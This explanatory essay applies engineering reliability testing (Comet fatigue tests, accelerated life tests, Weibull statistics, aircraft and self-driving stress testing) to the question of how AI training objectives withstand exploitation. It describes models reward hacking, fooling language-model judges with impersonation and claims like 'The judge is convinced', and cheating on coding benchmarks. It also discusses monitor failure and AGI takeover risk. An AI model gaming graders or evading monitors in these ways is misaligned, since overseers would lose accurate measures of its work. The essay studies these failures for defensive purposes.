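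In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba after 1,290 flights, and in April another broke up near Naples after 900, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. Investigators then repeatedly pressurized a third Comet in a tank of water. Its cabin failed after about 3,060 cycles, including 1,230 from earlier flights.

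Investigators estimated the stress at the corners of the windows at about 300 MPa under normal pressure, in an alloy that breaks at about 450 MPa. If stress rose in proportion to pressure, doubling the pressure would have produced about 590 MPa and broken the test section. The court explained that the section survived because the metal at the corners stretched permanently and the metal around it took more of the load. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched spots. The corners, where Comets in service would crack, therefore carried less stress in every later cycle than those of an ordinary cabin.

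The court called the overload "at any rate a partial explanation" of the discrepancy and accepted that there could be no direct proof. It also pointed out that the test section was only part of a cabin, closed off by a stiff wall near the windows, which may have changed the stresses there. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Aerossurance quotes, goes further and attributes the long test life "in large part" to the overloaded metal. Popular accounts often attribute the whole discrepancy to the overload.

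The cabins' lifetimes support the court's caution. The Comet in the tank had never been pressurized above 1⅓ times its working pressure, and it lasted about a sixth as long as the test section. But it lasted 2.4 times as long as the Comet lost near Elba and 3.4 times as long as the one lost near Naples. The difference between the tank result and the failures in service needs another explanation, such as variation between individual cabins or loads that the tank did not reproduce.

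Later experiments showed that the choice of loads matters. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, tested another retired Comet under pressure alone, whereas the investigators had also loaded the wings. Under pressure alone, the first failure came after about twice as many cycles, and cracks grew at about a quarter of the speed. They concluded that the usual simplifications in a fatigue test probably overestimate an aircraft's life in service, although they had too little data for a reliable analysis.

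De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the court that he had known the overload might lengthen the section's life. He had judged the margin large enough to cover this effect, and the court found his judgment reasonable given what engineers knew at the time. The section had survived about 20 times as many cycles as any Comet had flown. But nobody had measured how much the overload lengthened its life, so the true margin was unknown.

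In 1956 the British rules began to require a fatigue test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests. Modern programmes use one specimen for static loads and another for fatigue, as the engineer Bent explains in *Testing the Comet*, a letter to a trade magazine.

### Repaired objectives are new specimens

Developers who attack an objective and repair what they find are also strengthening the specimen where it failed. The repairs are worth making, but developers can no longer use the repaired tasks to judge the others. Suppose a developer repaired the 49 tasks in Rajan's audit until the stronger model could cheat on only 5% of them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks, and the other 451 would still have their original tests. If the 49 were typical, the best estimate for the others would still be the original 57.8%. Reporting 5% for the whole set would repeat the Comet mistake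 of judging ordinary specimens by strengthened ones.

The opposite mistake is to test an objective, repair it and use it without testing it again. The test result then applies only to the old version. A repair can also open a new loophole, just as the extra fans caused new failures in Hobbs's story. Developers can easily detect untested changes by recording a digital fingerprint of the task files with each result and comparing it with the current files.

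The effects of repairing a learned reward model are harder to contain. A developer who changes one test in a suite can usually tell which programs the change affects, but further training to stop a reward model from overrating long answers may shift its scores for every other kind of answer. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from before the repair describe the old model, so the developer has to fit the curve again to predict where quality will peak with the new one.

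Developers can follow the 1956 rule by keeping two sets of tasks. They attack the tasks in one set and study every exploit. They then apply the general repairs, such as a sealed grader, to both sets and measure the exploit rate on the set they have never examined. That rate applies to other tasks of the same kind with the same general repairs.

If the developers then read the exploits from the measuring set and repair those too, they can no longer use that set for measurement and need new tasks. Copies of the old tasks will not work, because they contain the same repairs. The developers also have to attack the measuring set the way users will. If people will train agents on the objective and then keep the best of many attempts, a test that only samples from a model not trained on the objective leaves out part of the load, as the pressure-only test of the Comet cabin did.

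## When service will be harsher than any test

General Electric's test bench stressed a compressor more than any kitchen would. Engineers who distrust such a test can run a milder one for longer. Developers who want an AI objective to last don't have that option, because the agents that pursue it in three years may be stronger than any available today. They have to use tests with weaker agents to predict how the objective will hold up under stronger ones.

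### The mechanism that nobody can discard

Suppose the part that fails through mechanism B when cool and mechanism A when hot will work at 180 °C, but the tester's oven only reaches 80 °C. At 80 °C nearly every sample fails through B, and B's Arrhenius line predicts a life of about 930 hours in service. A actually breaks the part after 20 hours. The engineers testing diodes could leave out an extra mechanism at high stress, but here that mechanism ends the part's life.

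A careful tester might still find signs of it. With the spread of lifetimes assumed earlier, about 4% of the samples at 80 °C would fail through A, so a tester who opened 20 of them would have a slightly better than even chance of finding one. At 50 °C only about one sample in a million would fail through A. Developers should therefore test an objective with the strongest agent they have and read its failed attempts at cheating. They will still miss exploits that need a skill the agent lacks.

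Stronger agents may not always put a harsher load on an objective. In *SpecBench*, coding models with higher general ability had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible tests and the hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, and the stronger ones also did better on the hidden tests, though none closed the gap. So for ordinary coding work, service under future agents might be milder than today's tests. Rajan's models, which were told to cheat, showed the opposite trend. A developer who doesn't know which pattern will hold has to plan for the harsher one.

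### Floods larger than any on record

Engineers do sometimes predict upward. The designer of a dam may need to know how large a flood to expect once in a thousand years, with only 50 years of measurements from the river. The usual method is to take the largest flood of each year, fit a curve to these values and extend it. In one standard curve, the flood that comes on average once in $T$ years is

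$$x_T = m + s\,y_T, \qquad y_T = -\log\left(-\log\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right),$$

where $m$ and $s$ come from the record. Another replaces $y_T$ with $(e^{k y_T} - 1)/k$, which makes extreme floods larger when $k$ is positive. The table compares the two for an invented river, with $k = 0.2$ and both curves passing through the same 2-year and 10-year floods.

| Average interval between floods | First curve (m³ per second) | Second curve (m³ per second) |
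|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 500 | 500 |
| 10 years | 800 | 800 |
| 50 years | 1,060 | 1,170 |
| 1,000 years | 1,540 | 2,270 |

The curves are hard to distinguish with a 50-year record, but the thousand-year floods they predict differ by nearly half. The method also assumes that the same process produces every flood. If all 50 floods on record came from melting snow, they give no information about the flood a hurricane would cause.

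Forecasts of rare behaviours in language models use the same mathematics to extrapolate to more queries sent to the same model. A new model is more like a change of climate, so the exploit rates of each year's strongest model are not draws from one unchanging distribution. The method fits better where many users give the same model different instructions and tools. A tester could try a hundred such set-ups and estimate how bad the worst of ten thousand would be.

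### Theories that engineers trust beyond the test

NASA's Parker Solar Probe was the first spacecraft to fly into the Sun's corona, its outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes (2026) recalls colleagues at an engineering firm who worked on one of the probe's components. They could test it for heat and radiation on the ground but not in the corona, and it worked the first time. Byrnes describes engineers modeling how the tolerances of each component affect the performance of the whole. They design tests to produce plenty of measurements, because a mismatch with the model may reveal something the model leaves out.

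A more alarming upward prediction came from the Manhattan Project, where some physicists asked whether an atomic explosion could set off a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. A 1946 report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, compared the energy such reactions would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, but the conclusion held even when the physicists assumed a rate that was probably far too high. They still called for further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

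Their calculation covers larger bombs because nitrogen obeys the same laws whatever heats it. The calculation could still have been wrong if it left out some process, and the report mentions a remote possibility of some less simple way of burning.

A theory of this kind for objectives would predict, before anyone runs an optimizer, which exploits it will use. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) starts from the observation that training can reinforce an exploit only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge, a language model that grades the answers, rewards it. The researchers measure how often each happens before training, predict which flaws the model will exploit, and then train it. Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 answers, about one in 9,200, fell into any of 14 known families of exploits.

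An exploit this rare can still take over on hard problems. Suppose that training multiplies the share of every rewarded answer by the same factor. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, an accepted exploit that appears once in 9,200 attempts stays 92 times rarer than the right answer. If the model solves the problem only once in a million attempts, the same exploit is 109 times as common as the right answer and makes up 99% of the accepted answers. Real training may not multiply all rewarded answers equally, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which it favours exploits over correct answers that earn the same reward.

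Such a theory is hard to use for future models because one of its inputs depends on the load, which here is the model. A nitrogen nucleus reacts the same way whichever bomb heats it, but each new model produces exploits at its own rate, including kinds outside the 14 families. The developer must measure that rate on the new model, which doesn't exist yet.

Prediction is already hard with existing models. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained very small language models on school mathematics, with other language models as judges. He screened eight measurements that he could make before training, chose the one that best predicted how badly the judge would be fooled, and fixed that choice before trying three new judges. It ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly. A simpler measure, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones at the start, ranked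 all three correctly. But a random guess would put three judges in the right order one time in six, so the test was too small to show which predictor was better.

### Weakening the scorer instead of strengthening the optimizer

When shipbuilders can't tow a full-size hull, they tow a model. For a model at 1/25 scale, they divide the ship's speed by five, the square root of 25, so that the model's waves have the same shape as the ship's. Friction scales differently, so they calculate it separately and correct for it.

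Engineers can also weaken the specimen. If their press can apply only 100 tonnes, they can find out what 200 tonnes would do to a column by crushing one with half the cross-section, because the stress is the same. This works only if the thinner column doesn't buckle before it is crushed. Cryptographers do something similar when they attack a version of a cipher that has some of its rounds removed.

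To test an objective, the tester would pair today's optimizer with a worse scorer, as a stand-in for a future optimizer facing the real scorer. The substitution is exact only if the outcome depends only on the gap in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models oversight of AI systems in roughly this way, as a game between players with Elo ratings. At a gap of 400 points in general Elo, which in chess gives the weaker player an expected score of about 9%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but only 9.4% in a war game. The model also has plateaus, where a player is too weak to do the task at all or so strong that extra ability no longer helps. The same gap can therefore produce different outcomes at different levels of ability, so a tester would need a separate conversion for each kind of task and range of ability.

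Wang tested the gap idea directly by pairing models of different sizes with judges of different sizes. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and said whether the final answer was correct. One judge accepted an answer that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The table's last column shows how much the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose late in training, as a share of the largest possible rise.

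| Model in training and judge (parameters) | Steps until the rise reached half the maximum | Rise late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, judge of 7 billion | about 190 (estimated) | 0.37 |
| 1.5 billion, same judge | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 billion, judge of 3 billion | 26 | 0.82 |

Tripling the size of the optimizer made little difference to how much it fooled the judge, though the larger optimizer may have reached that level sooner. Using a judge less than half the size more than doubled the effect. A tester who had used the smaller, 3-billion-parameter judge as a substitute for a larger optimizer would have predicted about twice as much cheating as the larger optimizer produced.

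That error is on the safe side, but it may not always be. The study is a preprint by a single author, its largest trained model is tiny by current standards, and testing only two optimizer sizes can't rule out a threshold at a larger size. Wang also says his 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap. Judges of similar size but from different families ranged from 0.37 to 0.85 on the measure in the last column, so a developer can't measure a judge's weakness by size alone.

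*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training the same starting model with a weak grader and with a strong one. The weak grader agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of judgements, and the strong grader on 92%. On an outside medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

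Like a hot oven in a life test, the weak grader made the failure happen soon enough to appear during the experiment. But converting step 200 into a prediction for the strong grader requires an acceleration factor, which can't be estimated from two graders when the stronger has not yet reached its peak. The series of reward models that Gao and colleagues trained is closer to what a tester needs, because its coefficients changed smoothly with size.

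The way the tester weakens the scorer matters too. Arunkumar and colleagues degraded an exact checker in several ways that developers commonly use, such as checking only outcomes or working from an out-of-date rulebook. Training against a degraded checker did no harm when it still ranked answers in the right order, as a language-model judge did. Checkers that accepted too much did more damage than those that rejected too much. In the original runs, damage grew 2.3 times as fast with selection error for lenient checkers as for strict ones. A tester who weakened a scorer in a harmless way and saw no exploits would learn nothing about the scorer's strength.

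Weakening a scorer is a more dependable way to find exploits than to measure how much a safeguard will help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers weakened a judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words. The model in training developed tricks similar to those it had used on the normal judge, especially impersonation and remarks such as "The judge is convinced". But having a second model criticize the answers over several rounds helped the weak judge more than the normal one, so a test on a weakened scorer can exaggerate a safeguard's benefit to the real one.

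A developer can treat such exploits as the findings of a HALT and try each one on the real scorer, where some will fail. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled at least one of three judges and showed them to a judge from another model family. The answers that had fooled the smallest judge rarely fooled the new one, while those that had fooled the two larger judges sometimes did.

### Should AI developers copy other engineers?

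In 2021 Joshua Achiam, whom Byrnes describes as OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter that people worried about extinction from AI were making one of the "dumbest mistakes" by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he called for a specification, hundreds of pages long, that would set out how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable.

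Byrnes, a former physicist at that engineering firm who now researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), agrees that the practices are valuable. He calls them the bare minimum for getting a system to work the first time in a very new situation. But he doesn't think anyone can apply them to AGI yet, because the engineers he knew started with things that AI developers lack.

The test engineers knew exactly what the product should do. A bridge designer, for example, can say how far the bridge may sway under a given traffic load and wind. Byrnes asks what the equivalent specification would be for an AI told to do what Jeff Bezos did and build an enormously valuable company. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist, and an AI would be valuable because it could invent such things.

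Byrnes disputes the reply that developers need only specify what the AI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that an AI that follows the letter of a long list will find loopholes in it, and that if it follows the spirit, the list could be a single line telling it not to do bad things.

The second half of this claim seems too strong. A person who means well still benefits from a detailed contract, because the details show what the other side wants. One commenter on the post notes that AI companies already write long specifications for current models and extend them as the models improve. A better specification brings the objective closer to the intended goal, but it doesn't show how strong an optimizer the objective will withstand.

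The engineers also knew the environment and had a model of the product that predicted success in it. Byrnes thinks both are missing for AGI. The AGI he has in mind would work in a world that may be radically different, using methods nobody has thought of, and nobody understands such a system deeply enough to say what it would do there. He expects any useful specification to describe the AI's motivation or disposition, but says he doesn't know how to write or test one.

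Another commenter compares this to rejecting robust engineering for cars because it can't solve every problem that cars cause in society. The commenter argues that developers could still make a single call to a language model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. Byrnes replies that this is like engineering a car for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour, when people will drive it fast in cold rain. The car may be 99.99% reliable on the track but 10% reliable in the rain. He notes that nobody has yet made a language model that resists every attempt to persuade it to break its rules.

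Both are right, but about different uses. An objective that works 99.99% of the time is worth having wherever its use stays inside the tested range, as much commercial work with AI probably does. It offers no margin outside that range. Another suggestion in the discussion is to rely on many AI systems, so that a few bad ones do little harm. If three independent monitors each miss one attack in a thousand, all three will miss the same attack only one time in a billion. But copies of the same model are likely to share weaknesses, and if one attack in ten thousand gets past all three for the same reason, the rate at which all three fail is about one in ten thousand.

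The sharpest disagreement is over whether gradual progress helps. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers might test each one at little risk and repair what they find. Byrnes argues by analogy that if people fear a weapon of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere, testing one at a tenth of that yield and then one at two tenths does not help.

The analogy works because ignition would be all or nothing. A small bomb that fails to ignite the atmosphere doesn't show how close it came, and a bomb that does ignite it leaves nobody to learn from the result. A small test would be useful if it measured temperatures and reaction rates, because physicists could compare those with their calculation. Using the test to check the theory fits what Byrnes says about good tests.

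Many exploits are less sudden than a burning atmosphere, and some give warning, as the channel that OpenAI closed in June did. Gradual testing helps with failures that appear early and can be repaired. But Byrnes worries about an irreversible failure, in which AGIs entrench their own power.

The same argument appears in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, an online essay. Steam pumps, such as the one Thomas Savery patented in 1698, had never needed brakes. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without them, and it allegedly hit a wall. The essay argues that safety methods that work on one AI may likewise fail on a superintelligent successor, and that there would be no second attempt.

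Commenters reply that developers will first train many smaller systems of similar design, and that a new problem is possible at each step but not necessarily likely. If $n$ steps have passed without a catastrophe and the next is no different in kind, Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of $1/(n+2)$ for the chance that the next step causes one. After five such steps, that is 14%, far from likely but far above what any aircraft regulator would accept. After a hundred, it is about 1%. The rule does not apply if the next step is different in kind, as Cugnot's was.

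### Rehearsing the leap

Developers can train and test an AI on safe inputs, where misbehaviour does limited harm, but they need it to behave well on dangerous inputs, where it has a real chance of taking control. They can't test that directly without risking a takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes" in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

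He doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. People trust a close friend not to kill them, though the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed on the Moon at the first safety-critical attempt. An AI also has to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will meet. But he worries that developers may be unable to judge the AI's work even on safe inputs, and that safe inputs become scarcer as the AI becomes more capable, because more situations give it dangerous options.

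Carlsmith proposes rehearsing the change from testing to service. In his example, developers have never been able to test an AI with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They want the AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power, even when pressing it would help with its task. They can train it with other groups of people, leaving out fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills, and then check whether it also avoids pressing the button with each of those groups. If it does, it will probably avoid pressing it with Dolphins fans too.

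He also proposes that developers increase an AI's abilities while it has only safe options, test it again, and only then give it dangerous ones. He argues that they don't have to reach superintelligence in a single leap, because a safe AI at one level can help make the next level safe. Byrnes's reply to gradual progress applies here too, since some generation must be the first with a real opportunity.

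Developers can practice upward prediction for an objective in the same way. Before testing a newly released model, they could use results from older models to forecast how many of Rajan's 49 tasks it will crack, write the forecast down, and then run the test. AI companies release new models every few months, so they could check their forecasts much sooner than cable makers, who must wait decades to learn whether an accelerated test was right. After several releases, a developer would know the typical error of a forecast one generation ahead and could use it to set a margin.

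Carlsmith points out that such rehearsals are limited because the dangerous change may differ from any that developers can practise safely. Five correct forecasts about test suites would not prepare a developer for a first break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

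## When the load is a search

To forecast how well an objective will hold up under next year's agents, a developer needs a way to quantify how much harder those agents will optimize it. Engineers measure loads in tonnes or volts, which mean the same thing for every part. Whether optimization has a comparable unit depends on how the optimizer reaches the objective's weak point.

Physics alone determines where a passive load falls. Snow presses on every beam of a roof, and the weakest beam breaks. A random search tries points without using earlier results to choose later ones, as when a thousand answers are drawn from a model and the one with the highest score is kept. A directed search uses the result of each try to choose the next, as in reinforcement learning or when an agent reads an error message and rewrites its code.

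### Large pieces contain more flaws

Random search acts much like a passive load on a large piece of material. In 1939 the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull proposed treating such a piece as a chain, which breaks when its weakest link does. If one link in a thousand breaks under a certain load, a chain of ten links holds 99% of the time and a chain of a thousand links only 37% of the time. The longer chain's links are no worse, but it has more of them, so it is more likely to include a bad one.

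For a solid piece of volume $V$ under stress $\sigma$, the chance of survival is

$$P = \exp\left[-\frac{V}{V_0}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}\right)^m\right],$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the stress that a piece of volume $V_0$ survives 37% of the time, and $m$ is larger the less the pieces differ in strength. With $m = 10$, a piece a thousand times larger is about half as strong, because $1000^{1/10}$ is about 2. An engineer can therefore break small bars in a laboratory and predict the strength of a large one, provided that the large one has the same kinds of flaws at the same density.

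Now suppose that one candidate solution in a million is an exploit that outscores everything else. A random search of $N$ tries finds one with probability

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N,$$

which is 0.1% for a thousand tries and 99.995% for ten million. Each try is like another link in the chain.

When the load is a search, the number of tries can serve as the dose, the single number that determines the load's effect. Ten testers who each draw a million candidates put the same load on the objective as one tester who draws ten million. The washing-machine bearing works the same way, with the number of washes as the dose.

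An acceleration factor works only if it applies equally to early and late failures, which is very nearly true of random search. If exploits are ten times as common among a second model's candidates, that model needs about a tenth as many tries to reach any given chance of finding one.

### A lock that clicks

Directed search breaks this rule because the chance of success changes from one try to the next. A six-digit combination lock has a million possible codes, so a random guess has the same one-in-a-million chance of success as the exploit above. Suppose the lock clicks each time the next digit is right. A person who listens can find the digits one at a time, in at most ten tries each, and needs about 33 tries on average for all six. If the lock clicks only when the first three digits are right, the listener needs about 500 tries on average for each half.

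| When the lock clicks | Average tries, random guesser | Average tries, guesser who learns | Random tries that one learning try replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2 |
| After the third digit | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After every digit | 1,000,000 | 33 | 30,000 |

On the silent lock, the learner can only avoid repeating a code. One try by the learner is worth 2, 1,000 or 30,000 random tries, depending on the lock.

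Which of the two guessers is the heavier load can even depend on the lock. Suppose a machine makes a thousand random guesses a second and the listener makes one. The machine opens the silent lock in about 17 minutes on average, and the listener needs almost six days. If the lock clicks after every correct digit, the machine still needs 17 minutes but the listener needs 33 seconds.

Many scorers reveal partial progress. If a test suite reports which of its 50 tests failed, an agent can get past them one at a time, honestly or not. With only an overall pass or fail, the agent has much less to go on. A developer can make an objective harder to search by returning less information, but honest agents then learn more slowly too.

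New skills and tools raise a different problem. Both guessers work through the same million codes, but a person with a screwdriver can take the lock off the door, which no amount of guessing can do. In Weibull's terms, the large bar now contains a kind of flaw that the small bars never had, so the strength of the small bars no longer predicts the strength of the large one.

### Does optimization have a dose at all?

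One can set out the case against a universal unit of optimization pressure in four steps:

1. A dose for optimizers would be a number such that, on any objective, the optimizer with the larger number is at least as likely to land on an exploit.
2. An optimizer that learns from its tries raises its chance per try by an amount that depends on the objective.
3. A new skill or tool gives an optimizer exploits that it could not have produced before in any number of tries.
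4. Two optimizers can therefore swap places from one objective to the next, so no number ranks them on all objectives.

The definition in the first step is stricter than most engineers would demand. Escobar and Meeker allow for test conditions that speed up some failures and slow down others, so that the harsher condition breaks more parts early but fewer later. Engineers still work with such parts, and a developer likewise needs a ranking to hold only for objectives like theirs. The conclusion allows for a number that works most of the time.

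There is some direct evidence that learning changes how much each attempt adds. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) starts from the observation that, after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, choosing the best of a large number of samples gives worse results. One possible reason is that training makes a model's answers less varied. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per sample of solving each of 100 tasks, while the trained model has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the rest. With one sample per task, the trained model solves an average of 54 tasks and the base model 5. With 100 samples per task, the trained model solves about 60 and the base model about 99. The paper concerns correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same if the models are looking for exploits. A tester who ranked the two models using one sample per task would therefore rank them in the wrong order for a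 user who draws 100.

Jones and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they compared two ways of searching for queries that draw harmful text out of a model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better queries than Claude 3.5 Haiku, at an assumed 10 to 100 times the cost. In one example, Sonnet's worst query got worse faster with each additional query, but Haiku still won at equal cost because it could write ten times as many. The result depended on both the number of queries and the quality of the model writing them.

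But the exchange rate was partly predictable. From small samples of each model's queries, the researchers forecast which model would find the more dangerous query for a given budget. They were right in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. So a tester may be able to measure roughly how two searchers compare on one kind of target.

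The logic of the claim about new skills is hard to dispute, but how often it matters is an open question. If most new models mainly use the old exploits more often, a single number could track them well for years and then fail badly on one.

### Distance from the starting policy

Practitioners can accept all this and still argue that some measure ranks optimizers well enough. The best-supported measure is the KL divergence from the starting model. It gives different results for sampling and for reinforcement learning, as noted earlier, but recent work has narrowed that gap.

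The ceiling on quality that Aouad and colleagues derived from the divergence budget holds for any optimizer. In their experiments, the best achievable quality grew with the amount of data in the same way for best-of-$n$ sampling and for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. The $R^2$ of their formula's fit differed by at most 0.01 between the two methods. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also cites theoretical work on when best-of-$n$ becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on divergence.

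The agreement is less surprising than it looks, because both methods chose from the same 8,192 answers to each prompt, all written by the starting model. The experiment therefore could not detect the effect of a new skill. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also cites results in which best-of-$n$ often wins more comparisons than reinforcement learning at the same divergence, so the two are not always interchangeable even on ordinary tasks.

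A limit on divergence does restrict a directed search. To raise the probability of some event from $p$ to $q$, an optimizer has to move at least

$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

units from its starting point. An optimizer that achieves this minimum makes the exploit more common and shrinks everything else in proportion. The table applies the formula to the one-in-a-million exploit and compares the result with best-of-$n$ sampling at the same divergence.

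| Divergence from the start | Chance of the exploit, best of $n$ samples | Highest chance that any optimizer could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002% ($n$ = 19) | 18% |
| 5 | 0.04% ($n$ = 400) | 41% |
| 10 | 6% ($n$ = 60,000) | 76% |
| 13.8 | 93% ($n$ = 2.7 million) | 100% |

At a divergence of 5 units, the chance can be one in 2,500 or two in five. Real optimizers fall between the two columns, and the better an optimizer's aim, the closer it comes to the right-hand one. A developer who wanted to keep the highest possible chance below 1% would have to limit the divergence to about 0.08 units. That would rule out nearly all optimization, since just keeping the better of two samples produces a divergence of 0.19.

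Divergence also can't be used to compare two different starting models. Rajan trained neither of his models on the tasks, so each had a divergence of zero from its own starting point, yet the newer one cracked more than twice as many tasks.

Divergence therefore seems a reasonable measure of dose when the starting model and method stay the same and the optimizer can only write answers. These conditions hold in some commercial training, but not for a coding agent that can inspect its environment, or when the model changes.

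Developers might measure the load by compute instead, which applies to any searcher, but a search that uses more compute isn't always faster. In the lock example, the machine did far more computing than the listener and was still slower when the lock clicked after every digit. Researchers who test aircraft have run nearly the same comparison, with computing time held equal.

### Searching for mid-air collisions

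Directed search is already a standard way to test safety-critical systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Near-collisions are so rare in a good system that ordinary simulation almost never produces one. The team therefore let a learning algorithm choose the chance events in the simulation, mainly the manoeuvres pilots make when they are not following an instruction.

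The algorithm runs a simulated encounter, receives a score, and uses it to decide which manoeuvres to try next. The score has three parts:

- a reward if the encounter ends in a near-collision, which the researchers define as two aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically;
- a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, if it doesn't;
- a sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of each step, which favours events that are likely in real traffic.

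The miss distance serves the same purpose as the clicks. A pass at 600 feet scores better than one at 6,000, so the algorithm can search toward closer passes. Without the third part, the search would return absurd cases. For example, another driver can always swerve into the car being tested at the last moment, but that crash reveals little about the car's design.

The search needs no access to the tested system's internals. It sets the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, replays the encounter, and observes the result. It builds a tree of the choices it has tried and tries the branches that scored well more often, while still exploring some neglected ones.

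The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. Plain random simulation ran on the two-aircraft problem with the same laptop and the same computing time. It found no near-collisions at any time budget tried, while the directed search found more as its time increased, so equal computing time did not apply an equal load.

The 18% is not an estimate of risk. In about 6 million encounters simulated without steering towards failure, a later version of ACAS X allowed a near-collision about 0.017% of the time. Many of the cases the search found involved odd behaviour, such as a pilot who first moved opposite to the instruction and then complied. Designers could prevent some of these cases by making the system intervene earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

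A more useful finding involved three converging aircraft. Each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and all three would then follow the same climb rate and close in on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, which suggests that the search finds faults that matter.

The team also ran a differential version of the search, which rewards failures in one system that a second system avoids. Among 2,700 starting positions, it found 10 where only ACAS X failed and 22 where only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. This agrees with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X was safer. An AI developer could use the same design to look for loopholes opened by repairing an objective, by rewarding an attacker only for exploits that work on the repaired version but not on the old one.

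A better search algorithm makes the test harsher. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and replaced the tree search with a deep neural network. The network found failures that were more likely than those the tree search had found, and did so more efficiently. A search therefore identifies only the most likely failure it can find, which may not be the most likely one that exists.

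### Adversarial traffic for self-driving cars

Stress testing of this kind produces a list of failures, much as a HALT does. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan also obtained a crash rate from a directed search. They surrounded a simulated self-driving car with traffic that mostly behaved normally. At selected moments, a neural network made a selected vehicle do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a probability that the network had learned.

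Training such a network is difficult because ordinary driving contains almost no information about crashes. The researchers deleted the uninformative parts of the record and joined up what remained. Mcity, the university's test facility, gives another driver running a red light as an example of what they kept. In one experiment, they removed 80.5% of the driving episodes entirely and 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining 0.7% of steps became good at causing crashes, while one trained on the full record made no progress.

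To turn the crashes into a rate, they used importance sampling, a statistical method for correcting a sample that over-represents some events. Suppose a driver in real traffic cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 opportunities, and the test makes it happen once in ten. The test has made the event 10,000 times as common, so each crash that follows from it counts as a ten-thousandth of a crash. In general, a crash that follows from a sequence of events $x$ counts as

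$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of that sequence in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test.

| | Ordinary simulated traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per test, before weighting | 0.000000158 | 0.00321 |
| Tests needed for the same precision | 190 million | 91,000 on average |

Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the adversarial traffic, but it reduced the number of tests only about 2,100-fold. The adversarial traffic needed about 290 crashes to reach the required precision, whereas ordinary traffic needs about 30. This is probably because the weights are uneven, so a few crashes with large weights can dominate the total.

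The reduction in testing was fairly stable, ranging from about 940-fold to 2,300-fold across highways with two or three lanes and trips of 400 metres to 25 kilometres. It was similar at a busy German roundabout. The same adversarial traffic also gave an accurate crash rate, about a thousand times faster, for a second model of self-driving car that it had not been trained against. The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and fed it simulated traffic. The evaluation needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

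So a directed search can have something close to an acceleration factor, at least when the load in service is fixed and known. The researchers could estimate $P(x)$ from large records of ordinary driving.

The weighting gives the right answer only if the test can produce every sequence of events that could cause a crash in real traffic. If the test cannot produce some kind of crash, weighting cannot account for it, and the estimate will be too low. For example, the study varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not the weather, so it doesn't show how often rain causes a crash.

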